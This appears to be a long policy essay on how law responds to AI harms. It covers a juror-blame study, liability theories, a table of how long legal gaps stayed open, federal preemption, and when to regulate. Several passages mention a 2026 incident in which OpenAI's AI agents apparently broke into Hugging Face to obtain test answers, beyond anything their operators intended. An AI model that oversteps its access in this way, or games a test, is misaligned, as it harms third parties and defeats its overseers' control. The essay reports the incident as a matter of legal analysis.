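Jurors might blame the AI even if lawyers may not. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* with 199 people recruited online in the United States. Each participant read two of four invented cases, which involved a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost data. In the lost-data case, an AI system deleted the business files of a man who had ignored two emails recommending backups.

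Participants first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension check in both cases, 69 (36%) assigned some of the fault to the AI at least once. One assigned 65% of the fault to the AI that deleted the files and wrote, "I also wouldn't put separate blame on" the company. Participants blamed the AI more often in the two cases where the company had contributed to the harm (about 40% and 37% of answers) than in the two where it had not (about 16% and 10%).

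The researchers wanted to know who received the AI's share once the AI was no longer an option. Three participants gave identical first answers about the leaked manuscript and then went different ways:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer, participant A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second answer, participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
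| Second answer, participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Participant A moved the AI's whole share of the fault to the company. Participant B divided it among the other parties in proportion to their existing shares. Participant C blamed the company less than before and the victim much more, which would cost the victim money, because most states reduce damages by the victim's share.

Participants had blamed the AI in 97 usable answers. In 71 of them (73%), part of the AI's share of the blame went to the victim or the user. That figure treats participant B's answer as shifting blame away from the company, which is debatable. If a proportional split is acceptable, the figure falls to 26 of 95 (27%).

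Nguyen and colleagues propose making careless deployers and users jointly liable, so a victim can collect the full award from whichever can pay. They also tested whether jurors who learned of such a rule would invent fault to trigger it, and found only a small effect. The proposal would not help when the blame moves to the victim, as it did for participant C.

The study is useful evidence that people blame software, but weaker evidence about verdicts. Participants read short summaries alone, without lawyers, witnesses or deliberation. The results on shifted blame come from only 74 people. Everyone was told that the AI could not bear fault, so there was no comparison group to show how much answers would have changed just from being asked twice. The result still suggests a weakness in AB 316, which lets a defendant argue that the victim or the user was careless, because some jurors are already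 inclined to blame them.

### Objective standards or legal personhood

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose that courts judge an AI agent's conduct by an objective standard, such as what a reasonable person would have done, instead of looking for intentions that software does not have. Where a rule requires intent, courts could presume that the agent intended the foreseeable consequences of its actions. The people and companies that design, deploy and use the agent would be responsible for meeting the standard.

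This would remove the main obstacle in a civil suit by Hugging Face. A reasonable person taking a test does not break into another company to get the answers, so the agents' conduct would fall short of that standard, and OpenAI could not avoid liability by showing that its staff had wanted something else. Ayres and Balkin stress that nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they used software instead of a person. The idea is much less attractive in criminal law, where it could mean convicting an engineer based on an intention that neither the engineer nor the software had.

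Mukherjee and Chang would treat an agent's behaviour as evidence, not as a basis for liability in itself. A court would examine what goals the agent pursued, what it could predict and what safeguards it had, in order to trace fault to the people who made the relevant choices. This approach is fairer to a developer whose careful design failed in a way nobody could foresee, but the victim would need access to the agent's records and an expert to interpret them.

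Legal personhood would make the agent itself legally responsible. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons", who would have to compensate for any damage they caused. The Commission never proposed such a status. Idaho and Utah have since passed laws that bar AI from legal personhood.

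The best argument for personhood is that a company is a legal person even though it has no mind, and people can sue it without identifying which employee was at fault. A registered agent with its own insurance could pay a victim like Shambaugh even if nobody could find its operator. But the payment would depend on the registration and the insurance, and a legislature could require both from operators without making the agent a person.

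Personhood could also shield companies from liability for their agents. Mukherjee and Chang, who reject personhood, describe a Roman rule for slaves who managed a fund for their masters. If a master had not ordered a transaction, creditors could generally recover only up to the value of the fund. An AI company could similarly give an agent a small account and leave victims to share it. Air Canada's losing argument would then have been more plausible, and Moffatt might have had to recover the C$812.02 from the chatbot instead of the airline.

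## How long each gap stayed open

By early December 2026, no statute or ruling had settled whether OpenAI was liable for what its agents did at Hugging Face in July. The fake Biden calls led to an official ruling on cloned voices within 18 days. Most of the other AI gaps that have closed took from one to about three years to close. Two cases from before generative AI, one in the Philippines and one in Massachusetts, help show how much these delays have to do with AI.

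### The Love Bug and the Boston subway

On 4 May 2000 a virus began spreading in emails with the subject line "ILOVEYOU". It crippled corporate email systems worldwide and caused up to $10 billion in damage, according to CBS News' *Love Bug Suspect Off The Hook*. Investigators traced it to a telephone line in the Manila apartment of Onel de Guzman, a former computer student, who said he might have released it by accident.

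The Philippines had no law specifically against computer crime. Investigators spent more than a month looking for another law that might apply, then accused de Guzman of theft and of violating a 1998 law on "access devices" such as credit cards. Pinsent Masons reports that the justice department's chief state counsel concluded that the 1998 law did not cover hacking. Prosecutors dropped every charge that August.

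By then the country had a suitable law, which President Joseph Estrada had signed in June, about six weeks after the virus appeared. It could not apply to what de Guzman had done in May. Cutler (2000) reports in *Philippines / Cyber Law* that the bill had spent four years in the Philippine Congress, partly because legislators did not understand it.

The Massachusetts case began on 11 August 2010, when two passengers on the Boston subway reported a man for pointing his phone up women's skirts. Transit police sent out a decoy in a dress the next day and caught Michael Robertson filming her. State law banned secretly photographing people who were "nude or partially nude", and prosecutors thought this covered him. On 5 March 2014 the state's highest court disagreed. The judges held that a woman wearing a skirt is not partially nude, whatever she has on underneath, according to WBUR's *‘Upskirt’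 Photos Not Illegal, Mass. High Court Rules* (2014).

Legislators passed a new offence the next day. The governor signed it on 7 March, according to WGBH, and it took effect immediately.

### Dates and delays

In the table, "none reported" means that no conviction or judgment applying the patch had been publicly reported by early December 2026. Some minor convictions in state courts never reach the news.

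| Gap | First documented harm | Official finding that the law fell short | First patch in force | First successful enforcement | Patch lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes of adults (US) | December 2017 | April 2023, New York prosecutor | 1 July 2019, Virginia | April 2026, under the federal Act | 19 months |
| Home possession of obscene AI images of invented children (US) | October 2023 | Early 2025, trial judge | None | – | Open after 38 months |
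| Chatbots that make sexual deepfakes (Britain) | 31 December 2025 | 3 February 2026, Ofcom | 6 February 2026 | None reported | 37 days |
| Cloned voices in robocalls (US) | 21 January 2024 | None | 8 February 2024 | None reported | 18 days |
| Faked recording of a private person (Maryland) | January 2024 | April 2024, county prosecutor | 1 October 2026 | None reported | 32 months |
| AI copies of performers' voices (US) | July 2023 | July 2025, federal judge | 1 July 2024, Tennessee | None reported | 12 months |
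| False accusations by chatbots | 3 May 2023 | 19 May 2025, Georgia court | 28 May 2026, Munich | 28 May 2026 | 37 months |
| Chatbots and suicide (US) | February 2024 | None | 21 May 2025, Florida ruling | None; settlement in January 2026 | 15 months |
| Break-ins by AI agents (US) | July 2026 | None | None | – | Open after 5 months |
| Love Bug virus (Philippines) | 4 May 2000 | August 2000 | June 2000 | 2005 | 6 weeks |
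| Upskirting (Massachusetts) | 11 August 2010 | 5 March 2014 | 7 March 2014 | Unclear | 43 months |

For sexual deepfakes, the patch lag was 19 months, from December 2017, when journalists first reported them, to 1 July 2019, when Virginia's amendment took effect.

That figure is for Virginia. In New York, the wait was 51 months, from August 2019, when Patrick Carey began posting, to November 2023, when the state's amendment took effect. Congress created the federal crime 89 months after the first reports, and Missouri still has no such law protecting adults. The starting date is also debatable, because people were using ordinary editing software to paste actresses' faces onto naked bodies long before 2017.

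Of the figures in the table, the 18 days for robocalls makes the response look fastest. The FCC had been looking into cloned voices since November 2023, so counting from the start of its inquiry gives nearly three months, and counting from the first scams with cloned voices would give even longer. There also probably wasn't much of a gap, since the 1991 Act already covered recorded messages like Steve Kramer's.

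The British figure of 37 days applies only to people who make the pictures. The ban on supplying tools for making them took effect 180 days after the surge on X. Apps that undress people in photographs had existed since 2019, so the gap was about seven years if counted from then. Ministers have still not made the regulations that would extend the Online Safety Act to chatbots like Grok's standalone app.

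Patches made by court rulings are hard to date. Judge Conway's order in Florida only let a mother's lawsuit continue, and another judge could disagree with it. If only statutes count, the first patch for chatbots and suicide is California's companion chatbot law, and the lag rises from 15 months to 22. The row on false accusations combines an American harm with a German remedy. The publisher in Munich got its court order 128 days after the first search, and Google has said it will appeal. Americans have had no comparable ruling in the 43 months since the false summary about Mark Walters.

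The second column of dates shows when the delays occurred. In Massachusetts, nearly all of the delay came before the court's ruling, because prosecutors believed the old law was adequate and had no reason to ask for a new one. The gap was closed two days after the ruling. In Maryland, the county prosecutor saw the problem within months of the Pikesville recording, but the legislature took another 29 months to fix it. New York falls in between, with an amendment that took effect seven months after the Nassau County district attorney said publicly that faking a sexual image was not a crime in the state.

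### Why some repairs were fast

Agencies and ministers can act quickly because they need few people's agreement. The FCC's ruling required a vote of its members, and the British offence of making a deepfake required a minister's signature. But the quickest fix after an official finding came from the Massachusetts legislature, which was in session when the court ruled. Maryland's legislature meets for only 90 days a year, so a bill that stalled there in 2025 was delayed by a year.

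Congress was slow mainly in getting started. Senator Ted Cruz introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act in June 2024, according to 404 Media. By then the gap had been open for six and a half years. The president signed the bill eleven months later.

How quickly a gap closes probably depends more on whether the legal text is ready than on which body acts. The FCC had nearly finished its ruling before the Biden calls, the British Parliament had created its offence the previous June, and the Philippines already had a bill. In each case a scandal hurried the last step. The short lags therefore leave out the earlier waiting, which was about eight months for the British offence and four years for the Philippine bill. Massachusetts is the exception, since its legislators wrote and passed a law creating a new crime in about a day.

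A gap is easier to close quickly when the problem lies in a few words of a statute. Any legislator could understand the defect in "partially nude," and New York's main change was to replace an image "of" a person with one "depicting" a person. Rewording a statute in this way would not close the gap for AI agents, because a legislature would first have to decide who should pay for the harm. Chatbot defamation raises a similar question, and it had the longest lag of any AI gap that has closed.

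Agreement that something is wrong speeds up a law only if people also agree on the wording. Hardly anyone defended upskirting, and after the Massachusetts ruling the House speaker promised to start work "immediately" and the Senate president said she was "stunned and disappointed". Nobody defended the Pikesville recording either, but film studios disputed the wording of Maryland's bill, which took time to negotiate. It also matters how well known the victim is. Few people outside the software world had heard of Scott Shambaugh, whereas Taylor Swift had millions of fans to complain for her in January 2024, and the surge of state laws on sexual deepfakes followed.

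Free-speech law prevents any American legislature from closing one gap by itself, the private possession of obscene images of invented children. This is the only gap of that kind. For the other gaps, free-speech law has affected how long fixes last more than how soon they come. California took less than two months to ban deceptive election deepfakes, and a judge suspended nearly all of the ban 15 days later.

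Eleven cases are too few to measure any of these influences separately. Upskirting combined a narrow defect, universal disapproval, a sitting legislature and no serious free-speech defence, so the two-day repair cannot be attributed to any one of them. The comparison still counts against the idea that AI has made law unusually slow. The upskirting gap involved nothing more advanced than a camera phone, yet it stayed open longer than any AI gap that has closed, at least when each gap is counted only until the first patch anywhere.

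### What the fast laws achieved

A short patch lag shows only that some new rule existed. The rule may miss many victims, fail in court, or sit unused.

The Massachusetts offence covers only people who intend to film secretly. Readers of *The "Upskirting" Law*, a blog post by Will Brownsberger, a state senator who supported the law, objected that someone who filmed openly would go free. Brownsberger replied that legislators had set this limit deliberately because they did not want to prosecute "teenage party foolishness", and that harassment law would deal with open offenders. The choice is defensible, but prosecutors now have to prove that the person tried to conceal the filming. In the Philippines, a lawyer told Cutler within three months that the new law was already out of date. The first reported conviction under that law came in 2005, when someone pleaded guilty to hacking a government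 website.

States passed deepfake laws quickly after 2023, but the laws were oddly inconsistent. Williams concluded in 2024 that an unrealistic picture might be criminal in Indiana but not in Idaho, and that a man who faked a picture out of affection might be guilty in Florida but not in Virginia. Virginia was the first state to act on sexual deepfakes, yet its law missed offenders whom a slower state's law would cover.

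Taking longer to write a law does not guarantee better wording. A sound recording prompted Maryland's impersonation law, and the state had two years to write it, but it still defined a convincing deepfake only in terms of images.

Enforcing a new law takes more time. The Justice Department announced James Strahler's guilty plea on 7 April 2026, according to *Ohio Man Is 1st Person Convicted Under Law Criminalizing Intimate Deepfakes* (2026). That was 323 days after the federal crime took effect and more than eight years after the first deepfakes. Michigan Public reports that experts think such prosecutions are becoming harder.

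The FCC's ruling was the fastest fix but may have accomplished the least, since the agency fined Kramer under a different law. New York's amendment took 51 months, but it clearly covers face swaps and no court has struck it down. California acted in under two months, but a candidate there was worse off in 2024 than a victim in New York.

### Gaps that are missing from the table

The table includes only gaps where somebody noticed the harm and complained, because unnoticed gaps have no first date. This selection bias probably makes the typical lag look shorter than it is, since legislators are more likely to act on gaps that attract attention.

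Many cases of harm can go unseen. WBUR reports that Boston transit police investigated 13 cases of secret photography in three years, on a subway system that averaged 395 million passenger trips. The true number was surely higher, because people who take such pictures try hard not to let the victim find out. Similarly, a woman who loses a flat because a chatbot falsely told the landlord that she was a thief may never learn why.

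A second bias works in the other direction. Harms that older law covered from the start are also missing, because they never became gaps. In November 2026 a federal court sentenced a Florida man to 47 months in prison for a cryptocurrency fraud worth about $260,000, in which he had used AI to mimic a popular streamer's voice. The Justice Department's *Port St. Lucie Man Sentenced to 47 Months in Prison* (2026) describes this as a scheme to defraud investors, and prosecutors apparently needed no new law about voices. A fair list of harmful uses of AI would include many such cases, each with a patch lag of zero. Leaving them out makes the law look less adequate than it is, but including them would not change how long people waited when the law did fail them.

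The seven AI gaps that have closed have a median lag of 15 months. That leaves out two gaps that are still open. The gap for home possession has already lasted 38 months, and the one for break-ins by agents could last for years. If the gap for break-ins also takes longer than 19 months to close, the median for all nine will rise to 19.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Several of the first American patches in the table were state laws, passed in Virginia, Tennessee and Maryland. If Congress had blocked new state laws on AI in 2018 and still not passed its own law on sexual deepfakes until May 2025, Virginians would have waited 70 months longer for one. The Trump administration and some members of Congress have been trying to impose limits of this kind on states, known as preemption. They argue mainly that companies cannot reasonably comply with 50 different sets of rules, and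 that start-ups would suffer most.

Congress has so far refused to preempt state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on those laws from a budget bill. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) describes another attempt that November.

President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing the attorney general to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. It does not itself invalidate any state law, as the law firm Baker Botts (2026) notes. It also told officials to leave child-safety laws out of the national legislation they were to propose.

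The pressure has had effects even without a court ruling. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by xAI against Colorado's AI Act, a broad law on automated decisions about people, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The state temporarily agreed not to enforce the Act against xAI. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the governor signed a replacement in May, and that the privacy group EPIC complained that it dropped safety and testing requirements. In Utah, a bill on the most advanced AI systems died in the state senate after the administration sent a letter, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Neither measure addressed a gap in the table, but legislators who expect a federal lawsuit may hesitate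 to support one that does.

By June, other states were increasingly regulating AI despite the order, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). That month the White House was offering Congress a trade that would block state AI laws in return for the NO FAKES Act and federal rules on children's online safety and age checks, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026). The trade would have given performers nationwide a right over copies of their voices, but people harmed in ways nobody had yet thought of might have lost the chance of a quick state law.

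In July the Federal Trade Commission voted to seek comments on a statement that federal law implicitly overrides state AI laws like Colorado's where they conflict with it. EPIC replied that the commission has no such power. No court had ruled on the question by the end of November.

How much a federal statute would affect future repairs depends heavily on what it covers. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. It preserved general law, rules for people who use AI, and protections for minors, so Virginia's ban on sexual deepfakes and an ordinary negligence suit would probably have survived. A broader freeze on laws about AI would do more damage to statutes that mention AI, like Maryland's, than to Tennessee's law on voices, which also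 covers human impressionists. Judges could also keep applying old tort rules, as the lawyer Lena Kempe points out in Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026).

The Democrats' victory in the November midterms has made a broad freeze much less likely. Lori Trahan, the Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, now wants the bill to set a minimum that states may exceed, although somebody would have to decide which state laws are more protective. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on 4 December that none of the three main federal bills on advanced AI would override stronger state laws.

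The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which is close to what happened in the break-in at Hugging Face. Most of its measures would start 18 months after enactment. If the liability rule is one of them, and President Trump signed the bill in January 2027, the rule would take effect in July 2028, two years after the break-in.

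## What the delays imply for harms not yet seen

Legislators, officials and judges have closed seven gaps in the law on AI, each time after the harm had begun. Scholars disagree about whether responding after harm begins is good enough for harms that nobody has foreseen. Some would leave nearly everything to general law. Others would write statutes that depend less on particular technologies, make AI developers liable for accidents regardless of fault, or regulate before any harm appears.

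### Leaving it to general law

Dickinson, who thinks existing defamation law can handle chatbots, makes a similar case for AI in general, arguing that it is "the future that needs protection from the law". He cites early elevators, among other examples. Courts already required builders to take reasonable care, but legislatures added detailed rules, and many states barred anyone under 18 from operating an elevator that travelled faster than 200 feet a minute, a little over two miles an hour. He argues that such statutes become outdated quickly, that big companies help to shape them, and that officials may enforce them selectively. He would allow new technology by default and have courts deal with injuries when they occur.

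Dickinson accepts that AI will produce some difficult cases. For example, a self-driving car might swerve to avoid an obstacle that isn't there, and nobody may be able to find the error that caused it. Courts could leave the loss with the victim, who may have insurance, or impose strict liability. They could also apply a 19th-century rule that treats some accidents as themselves evidence of carelessness, such as a barrel falling from a flour dealer's window onto a pedestrian. In 2013 a federal judge let claims over suddenly accelerating Toyotas go ahead even though the claimant's expert could not identify a specific software bug.

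His main cautionary example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the hacking law that Amazon used against Perplexity. Congress passed it in 1986 with sophisticated hackers in mind, and ten years later extended it to practically any computer connected to the internet. It also punishes people who exceed their "authorized access", so an employee who checked a personal email account at work, against company policy, might have committed a federal crime. Lower courts disagreed for years about whether this part of the law covered people who misused information they were entitled to see. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that it did not, so a police officer who had searched a licence-plate database for private reasons had not broken it.

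The break-in at Hugging Face gives Dickinson's argument some further support. A law that was once too broad now looks too narrow, because it requires intentional access and OpenAI apparently didn't intend any. But the general law he prefers may not help Hugging Face either, since negligence law rarely compensates strangers for purely financial losses.

Most of Dickinson's examples also come from civil law, and judges have much less freedom to extend criminal statutes. If New York had left the matter to its courts, prosecutors would still have no charge that fitted Patrick Carey's face swaps. Dickinson allows for legal change that is "rare, modest, and general", and changing a statute's wording from an image "of" a person to one "depicting" a person might qualify.

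### Rules that do not name the technology

Lyria Bennett Moses, a law professor at the University of New South Wales, partly agrees. She points out in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* that most inventions do not require the law to change. The law against murder, for example, applies whatever device the killer uses. Where the law does need to change, many lawyers recommend technology-neutral law, which defines a wrong by the conduct or its effect rather than by the tool used.

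*Supporting Responsible AI* (2023), from the Allens Hub at her university, UNSW, recommended this approach to the Australian government. The researchers saw no need to define AI in law and preferred to update privacy, consumer and discrimination law. One of their examples was Robodebt, an automated scheme that wrongly told Australian welfare recipients they owed money. It ran on ordinary programmed rules, so a law about AI might not have covered it. They accepted that a law should sometimes name a technique. For example, Australia banned particular methods of human cloning because a ban on human clones would have covered identical twins. The Human Technology Institute (2025) at UTS, another Sydney university, also prefers technology-neutral reform, combined with a review of legal gaps in the areas where AI poses the greatest risks.

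Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, doubts that careful wording is enough to keep a law from going out of date. She imagines a law requiring every car to have anti-lock brakes. A more neutral version would require every car to stop within a certain distance, whatever brakes it has, but it would still exclude a future car that stops slowly and bounces harmlessly off anything it hits. The only wording that could never go out of date is something like "All must act so as to preserve human life", which would give a car maker no guidance.

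She therefore relies on institutions as well as wording. Expert agencies would fill in and update the details, judges would interpret rules according to their purpose, and law-reform bodies would check the rules against each new technology. In that check, a reviewer first lists what the technology makes possible. For each existing rule, the reviewer then asks whether it made sense only because those things used to be impossible, whether it applies to them now, and whether that result serves the rule's purpose.

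This check would have worked well in New York. The state passed its intimate-image law in 2019, more than a year after journalists first reported on deepfakes, so a reviewer would not have had to predict them. The law was meant to protect people from sexual humiliation, which faked pictures can also cause, but its use of the word "of" excluded such pictures. An amendment that year could have been in force before most of Carey's pictures went online.

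Neutral wording has held up fairly well in the other cases. The phrase "artificial or prerecorded voice" still worked after 33 years, and the federal obscenity offence of 2003 covers "a visual depiction of any kind", so it needed no update for image generators. Delaware's reference to a particular kind of neural network and Texas's definition of a deepfake as a video have held up much worse.

Writing a law to be neutral about tools helps less when it is unclear who should be liable. The hacking law is already neutral in this way and may still not apply to OpenAI. Ayres and Balkin's proposed objective standard would address that problem, but choosing it is a decision about who should pay.

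Some of the institutions in the United States have also weakened since Bennett Moses wrote. She expected agencies to settle many ambiguities because courts then had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that requirement in 2024. Purposive interpretation is also limited in criminal cases, where the rule of lenity requires judges to resolve doubts in the defendant's favour.

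### Making developers pay, whatever their care

Someone who blasts rock with dynamite or keeps a pet tiger must pay for the injuries that result, even if they took reasonable precautions. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil compares developing the most advanced AI to these activities. He set out a fuller scheme in 2024 in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and was still presenting it in February 2026 at an event described in Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

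The scheme begins with strict liability. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim must identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. Weil expects this to be extremely difficult with advanced AI, and deciding not to build the system does not count as one under current law.

A second problem, which strict liability does not solve, is that some harms are too large for any company to pay for. According to the abstract of Weil's longer article, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes in which "compensation would not be feasible". A company that could never pay for a catastrophe has too little financial reason to prevent one. Weil proposes charging the company earlier, by adding punitive damages when a related but smaller accident happens.

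Suppose a weakness in an AI system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $1 trillion of harm that nobody could pay for, and a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing an accident that injures one person and costs $5 million. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $1 million. To make the company bear that cost, a court in the accident case would have to add $100 million to the $5 million, because a one-in-a-hundred chance of paying $100 million has an expected cost of $1 million.

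American courts do not currently award damages like that. They reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on a disaster that did not happen. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and in this example they are twenty times. Legislation could remove the first two obstacles but not the third. The court would also need estimates of the two probabilities, and the company's experts would dispute both.

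The last part of the scheme would require a company to have liability insurance before training or releasing an advanced system, and the amount required would rise with the system's dangerous abilities. Weil wants legislatures to enact all this before the first serious case. A court cannot announce its policy until somebody sues, and a company that does not expect to be liable has less reason to be careful.

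*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) replies to three authors who regard tort law mainly as a "gap-filler" until proper regulation arrives. For now, both Weil and those three authors have to rely on tort law. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls tort liability America's default way of governing frontier AI.

Few of the cases so far would have come out differently under Weil's scheme. The strict liability doctrine that applies to dynamite and tigers concerns physical harm, so even if a court applied it to AI, it would not cover Hugging Face's costs or the damage to Scott Shambaugh's reputation. The Constitution also rules out strict liability for defamation. The families who blame chatbots for suicides would benefit most, because they are seeking compensation for deaths and have to prove negligence or a defective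 product.

### How insurers treat AI

Several victims have also sued companies that may be unable to pay. Lovo filed for bankruptcy in May 2026 and Character.AI in October. Compulsory insurance might have left more money for the victims, though it would probably have helped the families suing Character.AI more than the voice actors suing Lovo. The actors accuse Lovo of deceiving them, and liability policies commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing.

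*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that insurance brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the kinds of AI loss seen so far. These include policies that cover AI developers against claims and policies that cover ordinary businesses for their own losses. Many older policies do not mention AI, so insurers may have to pay for a risk they never considered when they set the price. Insurers call this "silent" exposure.

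Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An insurer that adds one to a firm's general liability policy may be able to refuse a claim over something the firm's chatbot wrote. Air Canada could easily afford the C$812.02 it owed Jake Moffatt, but a small business sued for defamation might go bankrupt without insurance, leaving the claimant with little.

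Insurers have much less information for pricing catastrophe cover, because they normally set prices from past claims and there has been no AI catastrophe. If a legislature required cover that no insurer would sell, it would in effect ban the system. Weil might accept a ban in some cases, because he wants a more cautious decision-maker than the AI company to have a veto. An AI company would object that insurers might refuse because they didn't understand the risk, not because the system was dangerous.

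*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) draws on nuclear power law to address this problem. It proposes making the developer of an advanced AI system strictly and solely liable for a defined class of catastrophes, so victims would not have to work out which of several companies was at fault. The developer's liability would be capped well above what it could pay itself, and insurance would be compulsory. The cap makes the risk easier to insure, but victims or taxpayers would bear any losses above it. Weil designed his punitive damages to discourage those losses, so his plan would be tougher on developers but harder to insure.

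Dickinson would rely more on insurance that potential victims buy for themselves. Such insurance works reasonably well for car accidents and medical bills, because many people already have policies. Insurance would have done little for Eric Eiswert, whose main losses were his reputation and his place at the school.

### Regulating before the harm

People who want regulation before harms appear often cite a dilemma that the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his summary: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

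A related idea is the pacing problem, associated with the law professor Gary Marchant. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) describes it as the idea that innovation is increasingly outpacing laws and regulations. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) combines the two ideas, saying that policymakers must act early, when they know little, and that their institutions are slow to correct mistakes.

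Neither the pacing problem nor Collingridge's dilemma settles when to regulate. Dickinson also cites the pacing problem, but concludes that courts should lead because a detailed regulation may be out of date when it takes effect. Collingridge's dilemma is equally a warning against acting in ignorance. Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless, and recommended controls that could change as evidence came in. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar "evidence dilemma", in which early action can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave people exposed to serious harm.

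Britain and the United States passed laws on computer-made images of child abuse long before the technology was good enough to cause much trouble, which makes these laws a rare test of legislating in advance. Britain's 1994 amendment still covers realistic AI images. The US Supreme Court struck down the American ban of 1996, although Congress had foreseen much the same problem. The different outcomes had more to do with free-speech law than with foresight. The Senate wrongly forecast the cost of realistic fakes, but the mistake did not undermine the replacement law of 2003, because its new obscenity offence was broad enough to cover them.

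A legislature can also act early and still leave people unprotected if the law takes effect too late. The British Parliament had already passed its deepfake offence when the Grok pictures appeared, but the offence was not yet in force.

### Where the four positions part

Part of the disagreement is about whether the harm can be undone. A court can order Google to stop displaying a false accusation, and xAI could restrict Grok within days, but nobody can recall an image generator that thousands of people have copied to their own computers. Dickinson's preference for acting after the injury makes sense when one lawsuit can protect later victims. It makes much less sense when the tool can't be recalled, because Collingridge's warning about entrenchment then applies almost literally.

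They also make different assumptions about how much harm a mistaken law does. Dickinson thinks officials tend to underestimate this harm, and gives the example of drug regulators. If a regulator approves a harmful drug, the victims are visible and people blame the agency. If it delays a good one, the people who would have recovered never know the drug could have helped them. AI laws could do similar hidden harm, since nobody can count the satirists who decided not to post a video.

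The damage a bad law does also depends on how long it lasts. California's ban on deceptive election media was in force for 15 days before a judge suspended most of it, whereas the uncertainty that *Van Buren* resolved had lasted for decades. A legislature unsure of its approach could give a law an expiry date, which would limit the damage from a mistake without delaying protection. Dickinson might reply that companies spend money complying with temporary laws too, and that legislatures often renew them.

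Weil's position depends mainly on whether the defendant can pay. If OpenAI owes Hugging Face a few million dollars, the prospect of a lawsuit might be enough to make OpenAI more careful. If an AI system caused a trillion dollars of damage, suing afterwards would recover only a small part of it, even under a better-worded statute.

### When harm grows quickly

A delay matters more if the harm is spreading. Suppose a new kind of harm does one unit of damage in its first six months and then doubles every six months. It does 1 + 2 = 3 units in the first year and 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 in the first three years. Closing the legal gap after 36 months instead of 12 therefore allows 21 times as much damage, although the wait is only three times as long.

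For a doubling time of *d* months, the ratio is (2^(36/*d*) − 1) / (2^(12/*d*) − 1). It is very sensitive to *d*:

| Harm doubles every | Harm under a 36-month delay, compared with 12 months |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 273 times |
| 6 months | 21 times |
| 12 months | 7 times |
| 24 months | 4.4 times |
| Never (steady harm) | 3 times |

Speeding up a law can be worthwhile even when it is already late. With a six-month doubling time, 32 of the 63 units in the calculation come in the last six months, so a legislature that finished in 30 months instead of 36 would prevent more than half of the total.

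All this assumes that the harm keeps doubling, that a new law stops it completely from the first day, and that a quick law works as well as a slow one. Suppose instead that a law rushed out after 12 months stops only half of the later harm, while a law that takes 36 months stops all of it. After three years, the rushed law has allowed 33 units of harm and the slow one 63. Over the next six months, the rushed law allows half of another 64 units, bringing its total to 65, while the slow law's total stays at 63. Waiting is therefore better if legislators never improve the rushed law, but acting early is better if they amend it at any point in the first three years.

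Real harms rarely grow this steadily. Reports to the CyberTipline about generative AI rose fourteenfold between 2023 and 2024, equivalent to doubling about every three months, but this figure counts reports rather than crimes. The number of pictures posted by Grok also rose about fourteenfold, in nine days, then fell sharply when xAI restricted requests. No law had changed by then, so a calculation made in the first week of January 2026 that assumed continued doubling would have greatly overestimated the harm from waiting for the law to change.

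Legislators would usually have to guess the doubling time. According to Bengio and colleagues, there are many documented cases of people using AI for fraud, blackmail and sexual images, but systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remain limited. The illustration is more useful as an argument for collecting such data early than as a forecast. It also shows only relative harm, so a harm 21 times as large as a trivial one may still be trivial.

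### What past gaps cannot show about a catastrophe

None of the nine AI gaps led to a catastrophe, but that is weak evidence that the next one won't. If one gap in ten led to a catastrophe, the chance of seeing none in nine would still be about 39%. The nine are also not a random sample, because gaps that attract complaints tend to involve harms of a size courts are used to handling.

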